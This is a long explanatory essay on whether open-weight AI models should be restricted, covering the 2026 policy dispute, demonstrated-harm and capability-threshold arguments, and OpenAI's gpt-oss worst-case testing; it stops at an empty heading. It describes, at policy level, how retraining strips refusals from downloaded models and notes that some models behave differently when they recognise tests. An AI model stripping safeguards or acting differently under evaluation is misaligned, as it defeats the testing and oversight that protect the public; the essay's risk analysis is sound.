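# Is restricting open-weight AI models justified when they have done little harm so far?

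## Open-weight models and the dispute over restricting them

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Some open-weight models are small enough to run on a Mac or a gaming PC, while the largest need data-centre machines. Well-known examples are Meta's Llama models and the DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi families from China.

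Governments, companies and researchers disagree about whether the law should restrict open-weight models. Opponents of restriction point out that people have used these models very widely and no catastrophe has followed. Supporters reply that those models were weaker than the ones now arriving, and that nobody can take back a model's weights once they are released.

### Weights, access and "open source"

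A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, consists of a fairly short program and a very large file of numbers called weights. When someone types a question, the program turns the text into numbers, combines them with the weights through many multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into text. Training sets the weights and accounts for most of the spending. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Running a finished model costs far less, so a person who downloads the weights gets the product of that spending and needs only a machine to run it on.

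People can reach a closed model only through its developer's service. Bengio and colleagues set out a scale of access with several closed levels. A company may keep a model entirely to itself, offer it through an app, let programmers send it requests from their own software, or let customers fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own examples. In each case the file of weights stays on servers the company controls, so the company can watch how people use the model, cut off a customer, and fix a fault for everyone at once. With an open-weight model, the company releases the file for others to download, as DeepSeek did with R1 and Meta did with Llama 4.

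Most open-weight models are not open source in the strict sense, although journalists and officials often call them that. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, has written one for AI. It requires the freedom to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. It also requires the full training code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, so releasing the weights alone is not enough. Llama does not meet the definition because Meta attaches restrictive licence conditions and withholds the training code. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi, released its K2 model in July 2025 under a common open-source licence with one paragraph added. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), reproduces that paragraph, which required any product with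 more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name.

Michael Frank writes in *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*, a defence of open models for the Wilson Center, that some engineers regard calling open-weight models "open source" as heresy. He thinks most users treat open-weight and open-source models as the same thing because they want to run and adapt a model, not rebuild it from scratch. In the dispute about harm, Frank is right that the distinction matters little, because a person who wants to misuse a model needs its weights but not its training data.

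### What both sides accept

Nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. More than 200 companies signed Microsoft's open letter defending open models, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which acknowledges that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control". Anthropic, the American developer of the closed Claude models and the best-known company that did not sign, makes the same point. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a model, and Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual wrongdoers, but a determined one can use a copy that somebody saved or posted elsewhere. Similarly, a developer who finds a dangerous flaw can publish a fixed version but cannot make anyone install it.

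The developer also cannot monitor use when people run a model on their own hardware, because neither their questions nor the model's answers are sent to the developer. This is a large part of the appeal for businesses with confidential records, and the signatories of the industry letter count control over one's own data among the main benefits. If a customer rents an open-weight model from a cloud company, that company could still monitor its use. It also becomes uncertain where a model is being used. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), reporting jointly with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, describes how companies can adapt a downloaded model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

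Users can also remove the safeguards, which are the trained refusals, filters and monitoring that developers add to prevent misuse. Filters and monitoring run alongside a model, so someone who runs the weights privately can leave them out. Refusals are encoded in the weights, but further training can undo them. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that stripping the safeguards from the newest model by the Chinese developer Zhipu would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. Researchers are working on models that resist such tampering, but Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether these methods will work against real attackers. Opponents of restriction generally don't base their case on denying this. Frank, for example, notes the worry about removable safeguards and answers that the hard part of building a biological weapon lies elsewhere.

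These three facts mean that the usual remedies are unavailable if a release turns out to have been a mistake. How much that matters depends on what the model can do. The same facts hold for models too weak to be dangerous, so they don't show by themselves that a release is dangerous. Anthropic calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

### What counts as a restriction

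A restriction, in this dispute, is any rule that limits the release, hosting, use or download of weights. The proposals run roughly from mild to severe:

1. Compulsory testing before release. A developer must check a model for dangerous abilities, for example in cyberattack or biology, before publishing the weights.
2. Conditions on release. A developer may publish only on certain terms, such as holding a government licence or giving outside auditors access first.
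3. Limits on business use or hosting. The weights stay public, but companies may not use them for some kinds of work, or cloud providers may not offer them.
4. A ban on release. Developers may not publish weights at all, or may not publish those of models above a stated level of ability.
5. Limits on hardware. A government denies developers the chips or data centres they need, so that a model arrives late, or weaker, or never.

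The ordering is rough because the kinds overlap. A test with a pass mark, for example, bans any model that fails it. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes letting models into the American market only if they pass assessments for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. Limits on hardware come last because they take effect before a model exists, and they affect open and closed models alike. They are also the kind most clearly in force. Washington has restricted Chinese developers' access to overseas data centres, and The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes delays to flagship Chinese models partly to those rules. Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to become twelve or more if it loses overseas computing entirely, according to The Business Times' *US chip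 curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). These rules apply to the machines on which developers train models and don't restrict users' own computers.

A company that opposes a ban may still support other restrictions. Anthropic opposes banning open-weight models as a category, but supports compulsory testing of all sufficiently capable models and strict chip controls, which are at opposite ends of the list. The industry letter warns against "premature restrictions" without specifying whether a compulsory test would be one. OpenAI signed the letter, and it also told the New York Times that progress in Chinese open-weight models is a reason for a national framework, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Some of the apparent disagreement between these companies comes from using "restriction"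 to mean different items on the list.

### How the dispute came to a head

Two years earlier, on July 30, 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, published a report on powerful models with widely available weights. NTIA (2024) advised the government to monitor for risks but not to restrict "currently available systems". NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* lists the three options it weighed: restricting the weights, continuously evaluating the models while building the capacity to respond, or accepting openness. The agency chose the second and left open the possibility of restricting certain classes of model later. It also cautioned, rightly in hindsight, that the report offered "relatively little insight" into future releases.

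The Trump administration was friendlier to open-weight models in public. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) reported that in August 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, recalled that Washington had been debating a ban a year earlier, and suggested the government was against export controls on open-weight models. Privately, officials had been drafting measures against Chinese models during that same year. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes several, including an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach. Colleagues who feared stifling innovation blocked all of these measures.

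On July 16, 2026, Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3. With 2.8 trillion weights, it was among the largest open-weight models yet announced, and early comparisons placed it near the best American systems. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that people could at first use it only through Moonshot's service, because the company had promised to release the weights on July 27. Four days after the unveiling, Axios reported that the administration was again showing signs it might ban advanced Chinese models. Later that week, Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying an Anthropic model through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and the Entity List, a trade blacklist, would be "on the table" for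 such copying. Both men were objecting to theft, and the administration continued to defend open-weight models in general. Uren (2026) observed in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Beijing was apparently weighing export restrictions of its own.

The industry letter came out on July 24. Nvidia and Microsoft led the campaign, and the letter mentions neither China nor Moonshot (Shepard, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*). Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by August 2. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the company's reply on July 27. Critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, had accused the company of using safety to protect its business. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight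 AI ban* reported that Amodei denied ever having advocated a ban. On the same day, Moonshot released the weights of K3, the model that had set off the dispute, as promised. The file was 1.56 terabytes, too large for a gaming PC.

After the outcry from Silicon Valley, the White House backed away from sanctions and bans for the time being. In August it settled on a framework under which companies may voluntarily submit closed models for government review. The framework excludes open models, and Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) described the handling of Chinese ones as "far from resolved". On November 20 the chairmen of the two House committees recommended barring Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and called for an American open-weight initiative (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open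 weight AI draws rebuke*).

### The central question

The dispute in these months included disagreements about stolen technology, American firms becoming dependent on Chinese suppliers, and which companies would profit. These disagreements would be much the same even if open-weight models could never hurt anyone. A former Commerce Department official quoted by the New York Times thought the fight was mostly about money. An analyst at the Council on Foreign Relations said that nobody in Washington was then pushing to ban open-weight models as such, and that the discussion was about Chinese models, most of which happen to be open-weight.

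The narrower question here is whether a record of little harm from the open-weight models released so far would count against restricting the next, stronger model. The developer's nationality has no bearing on it.

People who think the lack of harm so far counts against restrictions tend to hold a demonstrated-harm standard, under which a government may restrict a technology only if there is evidence that it has caused harm or is clearly causing it. The industry letter leans toward this standard in its reference to protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". People who disagree prefer a capability threshold, under which stricter rules apply once a model reaches a measured level of ability, whether or not harm has occurred. Anthropic's call to test capable models before release fits this approach. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting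 early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to harm. Waiting is less risky with a closed model, because the developer can withdraw it after the first bad incident, whereas copies of an open-weight model will already be in circulation by then.

The answer may depend on the restriction and the model. The lack of much harm so far might be good evidence about a new model that can do roughly what its predecessors could, but poor evidence about one with new capabilities. It might also be reason enough to reject a ban but not a compulsory test, which does less damage if the fear behind it turns out to be unfounded.

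## The case against restriction without demonstrated harm

The argument against restricting open-weight models has four premises:

1. People have downloaded and run these models on a very large scale for years.
2. No major harm has followed.
3. A government should restrict a general-purpose technology only on specific, confident evidence of harm.
4. Whoever wants the restriction has to produce that evidence.

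People who accept all four premises conclude that open-weight models should circulate freely, since nobody has produced the evidence of harm. Premises 1 and 2 are factual claims. Premises 3 and 4 make up the demonstrated-harm standard and concern how governments ought to behave, so download figures can't settle them.

### How widely people use these models

Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, began recording downloads in June 2020, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) followed about 1,500 leading language models and counted 2.04 billion downloads by March 2026, six times the total a year earlier. Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, announced in August that Qwen alone had passed 3 billion downloads in six months, according to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*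 (Rai, 2026). *The ATOM Report* counted only 154 million Qwen downloads in February, so Alibaba is probably including more models or more download sites.

People also adapt the models by training them further or converting them, and each new model made this way is called a derivative. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives. Hugging Face counted 151,448 in its August survey, with roughly 200 more appearing each day, according to the analyst firm Constellation Research. By December 1 the count had passed 170,000, according to a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's autumn survey, 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). That fits the daily rate, so Hugging Face's count seems safer to use.

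Lambert and Brand define a download as any request for a model's file, so none of these numbers is a count of people. Automated testing systems download the same small model repeatedly, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers adds one to the total. Hugging Face (2026) reported 13 million users in 2025, which is probably a better guide to how many people are involved.

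Premise 1 is true on any of these counts. But about 75% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion weights, whereas Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Automated downloads exaggerate small models' share, and many people use large models through hosting companies without downloading them. Even so, the long experience that supports the argument is mostly with small models.

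### Permission by default

The fullest recent defence of the other premises is *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, a guest essay published by AI Frontiers in August 2025. The essay concedes that an open model is easier to misuse than an equivalent closed one and may be impossible to withdraw. Its version of premise 2 is that even the best models of the time gave bad actors "only negligible advantages", partly because other defences still worked. For example, banks can block suspicious payments, and suppliers can control the ingredients of weapons.

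The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible*, a response to the reports of a possible ban in July 2026, goes further, citing research that found no evidence that open-weight models are more vulnerable to misuse than closed ones. That finding is hard to reconcile with how easily a downloaded model's safeguards can be removed. The essay's weaker claim is a better basis for the argument, since a model can be easy to misuse and still be of little help to a criminal.

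On premise 3, the essay holds that "powerful open models should be permitted by default". Under this rule, a government may restrict a model only if it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce, and only if the evidence for that risk meets a minimum level of confidence. The essay argues that the existing evidence falls well short of this. It cites the first International AI Safety Report (2025), which found that experts disagreed widely about the chance of losing control of advanced AI, and which called the real-world effect of AI on attempts to make pandemic pathogens unclear.

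Much depends on how a government should treat low-confidence estimates of risk. The essay describes risk as a product of the probability of harm, its consequences, and the confidence of those estimates. Taken literally, this means that the less anyone knows about a danger, the smaller the risk. Suppose that three equally credible assessors put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.01%, 1% and 10%. The average is about 3.7%, well above the middle estimate, so their disagreement is a reason for more concern rather than less. Discounting an estimate makes more sense as a correction for bias. Some alarming estimates come from companies that sell closed models, and a reader might reasonably discount those, but uncertainty alone isn't a reason to suspect bias.

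The case for premise 4 begins with the fact that nobody can prove a general-purpose tool harmless. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an earlier essay against licensing AI models, gives the examples of a computer and a pen, since nobody can guarantee that either won't be used for harm. If developers had to prove that a model could never cause harm, they could never release one. The 2025 essay adds that the burden would fall more heavily on open developers. A closed developer can comply with a licence or a liability rule because it controls who uses its model, which an open developer cannot do.

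The 2023 essay also warns that the effects of regulation may be impossible to undo, because rules that concentrate AI in a few companies could make those companies too powerful to challenge. This is the best reply to the argument that released weights can't be recalled, since it shows that regulation could also do irreversible harm. But the harm from regulation is less permanent, because a legislature can repeal a bad law, even if the companies that benefited from it keep some of their lead.

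The AI Frontiers essay does accept some duties for developers. It would let governments, if necessary, require frontier developers to obtain outside evaluations before release and share the findings with public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. Developers would also have to document a release decision that takes account of foreseeable risks. The essay sees few good objections to this level of transparency, which it compares with practice in healthcare, finance and transport. Compulsory testing before release is a restriction in the broad sense, so the essay allows some restriction even though it defends permission by default. Such testing would also give the government a way to obtain evidence it can be confident in before anyone gets hurt. The essay does not make clear how bad a test result would have to be before the government could overrule the developer.

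### What the industry letter asks for

The open letter of July 24, 2026 states the same view, often less exactly. Its signatories argue mainly from benefits: cheaper access for small firms and universities, competition among suppliers, and customers' control over their own data. They also argue that openness can improve safety, because outsiders can examine an open model for faults, while relying on a few closed models creates a few points at which everything can fail. They add a claim about defenders against cyberattack. The signatories don't assert premise 2. They give no account of how much harm open-weight models have done, and they grant that these models carry "real and distinct risks".

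In a passage about what openness makes possible, the signatories favour testing and protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", and object to assuming that closed systems are safer by default. The text Microsoft published doesn't define "demonstrated". It could mean that somebody has suffered the harm, or that testers have shown a model can cause it. The sentence containing the phrase also mentions evaluation and red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), which would fit the second reading. On that reading, a laboratory result could justify a restriction before there were any victims, and the standard would be close to a capability threshold. The signatories may not agree on which meaning they intend.

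### The argument from home use

The simplest form of the argument is that many people have run open-weight models at home, unmonitored, and no catastrophe has followed. These models run on a Mac or a gaming PC, and programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people with little technical knowledge use them. Sun (2026) writes in *Transformers now runs llama.cpp quants* that running models on a laptop has become much easier.

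Published defences seldom make this argument. The closest is *Open ‘AI’ models are the future*, a blog post by a linguist at the University of California, San Diego, who takes it for granted that the models are harmless. The linguist urges readers to try local models and predicts that they'll be shocked by how well these work "for some tasks even on consumer hardware". The linguist also dismisses as laughable the suggestion of "banning certain large matrices of numbers" to protect a few companies' business, and favours open models because scientists can run controlled experiments only on a model they control, and because private work never leaves the computer.

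The programmer who blogs as antirez believes that AI may soon be very dangerous, but ranks open weights as "the mildest" of its risks. The programmer expects the first serious incident to happen inside a frontier laboratory during the testing of a new model. This ranking only compares risks, and even the mildest of them can still call for some precaution.

Home use of open-weight models supports the case against restriction more strongly than its defenders have argued. When a closed model causes no harm, the developer's monitoring may be the reason. A model on a private computer has no such monitoring, so if it causes no harm, the most likely explanations are that it can't do much damage or that few of its users want to. This is reassuring about the models people run at home, but much less so about Kimi K3, which they can't run there.

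### Present models and future models

The conclusion that open-weight models "should circulate freely" conflates the modest claim that models already in circulation should stay unrestricted with the more ambitious claim that future, stronger models should be unrestricted too.

Many critics of open release accept the modest claim. Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, objects only to open-weight models with dangerous capabilities. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, the LessWrong writer danielms (2026) wants governments to stop frontier AI development but sees no need to ban open-weight models for that purpose, because "current open weight models are not about to start recursively self improving" (building ever stronger successors to themselves). The words "current" and "immediate" limit this claim to the present. The writer works for a company that serves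 open-weight models.

The ambitious claim needs a further premise, that stronger models will do no more harm than weaker ones have. Premise 2 is about models that people have already used, so it doesn't establish whether a new model that can do something none of them could do would be harmless.

This argument has some merit. According to the AI Frontiers essay, Meta's first Llama and DeepSeek's R1 both alarmed American legislators, but neither materially increased catastrophic risk. Open-weight models also tend to reach a given level of ability some months after closed ones, so people have usually seen what a model at that level can do before they can download one. But the closed model was under supervision during those months. And earlier false alarms are weak evidence about a new ability that would make an otherwise failed attack succeed.

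A defender of this argument can avoid predicting that the next model will be safe by relying on the burden of proof. Models would then stay unrestricted until somebody showed that restriction was justified. This version is consistent, but it no longer depends on the years of harmless use and would apply just as well to a technology released yesterday. It also assumes that evidence of harm will appear while a government can still act on it, which is doubtful once the weights are public.

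Defenders have a reason to argue for more than protecting models that are safely behind the frontier. If the law protects only those, people who depend on open weights will always have inferior tools. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open-weight models good. Lambert (2026), in *6 months to live for open models*, fears that policy could make them "a permanent second class citizen". He thinks this threat is more serious than earlier ones because the government had already begun to act against closed models. Rai mentions one such action, a brief ban that summer on overseas access to Anthropic's Fable 5.

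### How the law treats other technologies

The AI Frontiers essay supports premise 3 with a comparison. People wouldn't accept restrictions on speech, groceries, electricity or the web without compelling evidence of harm, it argues, so they shouldn't accept them on AI. Actual practice varies a good deal more than this, as American law shows in broad outline:

| Technology | Before release | After release |
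|---|---|---|
| New medicine | The maker must show that it is safe and effective for a stated use | The regulator can have it withdrawn |
| New airliner | The maker must show that the design meets safety standards | The regulator can ground it |
| Ordinary software | The maker needs no approval | The maker can issue a fix, and victims can sometimes sue |
| Speech | The government can almost never demand approval | Courts punish narrow categories, such as incitement |

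Makers of medicines and aircraft bear the burden of proof, and regulators require drug trials without waiting for a particular drug to injure somebody. Groceries and electricity don't fit the essay's comparison very well either, because food producers must follow hygiene rules and builders must follow wiring codes whether or not anyone has been harmed. The comparison is a stronger argument against limits on who may have a technology than against safety rules for its suppliers, and the essay itself speaks well of fire codes.

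Defenders can fairly reply that a medicine has a stated use, so its maker knows what to test, whereas a language model has no single use. That makes it more like software or speech, which the law permits by default. A regulator therefore couldn't sensibly demand proof that a model is harmless in every use, but this doesn't rule out a test for one specified danger, such as whether the model can guide a novice through making a pathogen.

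The demonstrated-harm standard has some historical support. Congress did not require drug makers to show that new medicines were safe until 1938, after a preparation containing a poisonous solvent had killed more than 100 people. But the law then applied to every new drug, including those that had never hurt anyone. The precedent therefore supports waiting until some product of a given kind has caused harm, but not waiting again for each new one.

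Speech also resembles open weights in that nobody can recall a text once it is published, yet American law protects publication. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, even though he considers it unclear whether weights count as speech. The legal protection for publication has had exceptions. In 1979 a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works, before it had caused any harm. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere.

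Premise 3 is therefore too strong as a description of what governments do. A narrower version, that a general-purpose technology should be unrestricted unless there is good reason to think a single misuse could be catastrophic, is easier to defend. Under that version, most open-weight models would be left unrestricted, but whether the next one would be depends on what it can do.

### What has changed since the 2025 essay

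The claim that the best models offered bad actors negligible advantages is now out of date. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, reports a UK AI Security Institute estimate that in July 2026 leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability. They had caught up with closed models from around the turn of the year, which didn't exist when the claim was made. The claim might still be true of the newer models, but its defenders would need newer evidence.

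The essay also described a persistent gap between open models and the frontier, with companies openly releasing only models that trail it. The gap has since become small on some tests. 凤凰网 reports that Hugging Face's autumn survey put leading open models two to five months behind closed ones of similar performance. On a software engineering test, Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 each solved 69% of tasks, against 70% for Claude Fable 5 and 74% for the leading model. On a test of scientific work, however, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13% against 63% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and most of the open models tested scored below 10%.

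Some of what the essay reported about American companies has also changed. It described Meta as retreating from openness, but Meta has since released Muse-Glimmer-30B under a permissive licence, though the release of a model that size is weak evidence of Meta's plans for its largest ones. It also named OpenAI as a supporter of licensing and export controls for frontier models, and OpenAI later signed the industry letter.

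The essay also urged the government to improve its ability to monitor AI risks and to fund better evaluation methods, steps it called consistent with the Trump administration's goals. But the administration's voluntary review covers only closed models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, notes that this seems to leave out American open models from Meta and Reflection AI as well as Chinese ones. The federal review therefore doesn't provide even the outside evaluation that the essay accepted for the models it defended.

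## The case for restriction at a capability threshold

Supporters of a capability threshold usually accept that open-weight models have done little harm so far, but they deny that this is good evidence about more capable models. They argue that some kinds of harm become possible only above a certain level of ability, and that the models people have been running were below it. Developers can measure a model's abilities before release, but if they mistakenly release the weights of a model above that level, nobody can take them back. Supporters therefore think the decision to release a model should depend on what it can do rather than on how much harm earlier models did.

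### Why serious harm might appear suddenly

The harm AI models do can grow suddenly even if the models improve gradually, because a serious attack has many steps and every one of them has to work. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, multiply the chances of success at each step to get the chance that the whole attack succeeds. Suppose an attack has ten steps and a model manages each of them half the time. The attack will succeed about once in a thousand attempts. If the model improves to 90% on each step, the attack will succeed about once in three attempts.

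Closed models have shown this pattern in a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Anterola and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, completed 11 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 16, but neither ever finished the attack. Two models from April 2026 did, GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. The count of completed attacks therefore stayed at zero until April, although the average number of steps had been rising for months.

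The argument is strongest for projects that achieve nothing unless they are complete, such as making a pathogen. It is weaker for breaking into computer networks, where an attacker can often choose between a deceptive email and a software flaw and needs only one of them to work. Even a partial intrusion may yield some stolen data, and a person can do the steps that a model can't. Harm from intrusions should therefore increase more smoothly as models improve, and the record of past harm would then give some warning.

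### What the clean record covers

There is good evidence that earlier models were below the dangerous level. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), which sets the company's rules for dangerous abilities, reported that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. Open-weight models were generally weaker at the time. By 2026 the situation had changed for closed models. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" for cyberattack, the lower of its two danger levels, and later said it could not rule out the upper level, "Critical", for a newer system.

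Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) conclude in *Beyond the Binary* that the absence of catastrophic misuse "should not be mistaken for evidence of safety". That is slightly too strong, because the absence of misuse is evidence about models of the same ability, and it would become better evidence over time. If open-weight models above a threshold circulated for years without serious harm, supporters of the threshold would have to move it or give it up, but they rarely say how many years that would take.

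A government that waited for demonstrated harm could do nothing about the dangers OpenAI tracks until one of them had happened. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it with existing tools and without frontier AI. It notes that such cases may need significant safeguards against "harms that have never been realized".

### Releasing and waiting

A developer can publish withheld model weights later, but it can't recall them once they are public. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of open-weight risk. This asymmetry favours waiting when the danger is uncertain, because waiting keeps both options available.

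However, while a model is withheld, researchers, businesses and people defending computer networks go without it. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that withholding a model delays only those who can't get a comparable one elsewhere. A well-funded attacker may find a substitute sooner than a small hospital. There is therefore a good case for a pause long enough to test a model, but a weaker one for withholding it indefinitely.

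### How a threshold works

OpenAI's framework shows how a company writes a threshold and applies it. It concerns only severe harm, by which OpenAI means thousands of people killed or gravely hurt, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It covers AI self-improvement as well as the two areas below:

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | The model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological threat without human help |
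| Cybersecurity | The model automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |

Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have crossed a threshold. An internal safety group reviews the results and can ask for deeper investigation, such as laboratory studies, before making a recommendation to the company's leadership. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI has to stop developing it until the company has worked out what safeguards would be enough.

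The framework lists three kinds of protection against malicious users: refusals that are hard to get around, monitoring, and limiting access to trusted people. None of them works once the weights are published. A High rating would therefore seem to rule out open release, although OpenAI didn't write the rule as a ban. The one exception is that OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer has already released a comparable system with weaker ones, but only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

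Critics can fairly call such lines arbitrary, because people will disagree about what counts as "meaningful" help and companies have drawn their lines in different places. Anterola and colleagues found that OpenAI's cyber threshold depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm to expect from it. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 had no cyber threshold, even though the company wants the law to require cyber testing.

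They propose a shared minimum standard with several levels. A model reaches the lowest level if it can complete the 32-step network attack at all within a fixed computing budget. They chose this threshold because the change from never succeeding to sometimes succeeding is easier to defend than any particular success rate. To guard against lucky results, they require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, but with their statistical method, a single lucky success meets that condition.

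Setting several levels also softens the "regulatory cliff", where a tiny difference in score brings a large difference in obligations. A closed developer can add precautions one at a time as its models improve. Having several levels helps less with open weights, which are either public or not, so some cliff will remain. Drink-driving limits have the same problem, but few people think they should be abolished because of it.

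### A worked case: gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since 2019. Before the release, its researchers tried to make the larger of the two versions as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers had usually tested whether a model refuses harmful requests, although an attacker can retrain it to comply. The researchers imagined a skilled team of attackers with millions of dollars' worth of computing, able to retrain gpt-oss but not to build such a model from scratch.

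The researchers first rewarded the model for answering unsafe requests. Its refusals fell almost to zero, and it kept its general abilities. For biology, they trained it to search the web and gave it specialist problems, including laboratory procedures with errors inserted by another model. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles and reserved the professional-level puzzles for the final test.

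They compared the results with those of OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had already rated below High. For biology, they also compared them with the competing open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

The retraining made a large difference in biology. On long written questions about creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model beat the experts' score of about 20%. The retrained model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. Compared with o3, it scored one point higher on one of OpenAI's tests and lower on the others. On four tests run with the outside group SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access.

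The retraining did little to improve gpt-oss's cybersecurity abilities. Every version scored below o3 on the puzzles, and no model solved any of five simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional ones. They concluded that it might add slightly to the biological abilities of open-weight models but was not a major advance, and OpenAI released it partly for this reason.

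The researchers didn't retrain the rival open-weight models, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. But their training sets were small and their tools simple, so a determined attacker might make the model more capable than they did. The safety margin in biology was also narrower than the comparison with o3 suggests, because OpenAI had begun treating a stronger closed system, ChatGPT Agent, as High a month earlier.

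Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a baseline that keeps rising, under its own rules and without outside oversight. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge the first problem. If each developer shows only that its model adds little to the last one, a series of small steps can take open-weight models past a dangerous level of capability. A fixed threshold prevents this, which is a reason to use one alongside comparisons with rivals. SecureBio helped with the testing, but OpenAI made the release decision alone. DeepSeek and Alibaba released similar models within weeks and published no comparable tests.

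### What tests can establish

The claim most open to challenge is that developers can measure a model's abilities before release. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that today's tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Testers who fail to find an ability may not have looked in the right way. Zhang also reports that Anthropic, after extensive tests of Claude Opus 4.6, could not confidently rule out that the model could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested and behave differently.

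Open weights make testing harder because people will keep modifying the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that test results for the released model don't carry over to its derivatives. Testing every derivative is impractical because there are many thousands of them and, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), simulating attacks on each takes a lot of computing. Retraining a model to be harmful before its release, as OpenAI did, is the best available answer. It lets testers examine the worst modifications they can think of at the time.

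Tests can also overstate danger. Most of the biology tests for gpt-oss were written questions, and someone who gets good answers from the model may still fail in a laboratory. OpenAI concedes that its biology ratings rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" and can't definitively predict misuse.

Many results will therefore be inconclusive, and a rule has to specify what happens then. An inconclusive result would block the release if the developer must show that the model is below the threshold, but allow it if the government must show that the model is above. Testing doesn't settle who should bear the burden of proof, but it limits that dispute to models near the threshold. The dispute matters more for open developers, because they must either publish the weights or withhold them, while a closed developer can add safeguards and release the model anyway.

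### Amodei's position

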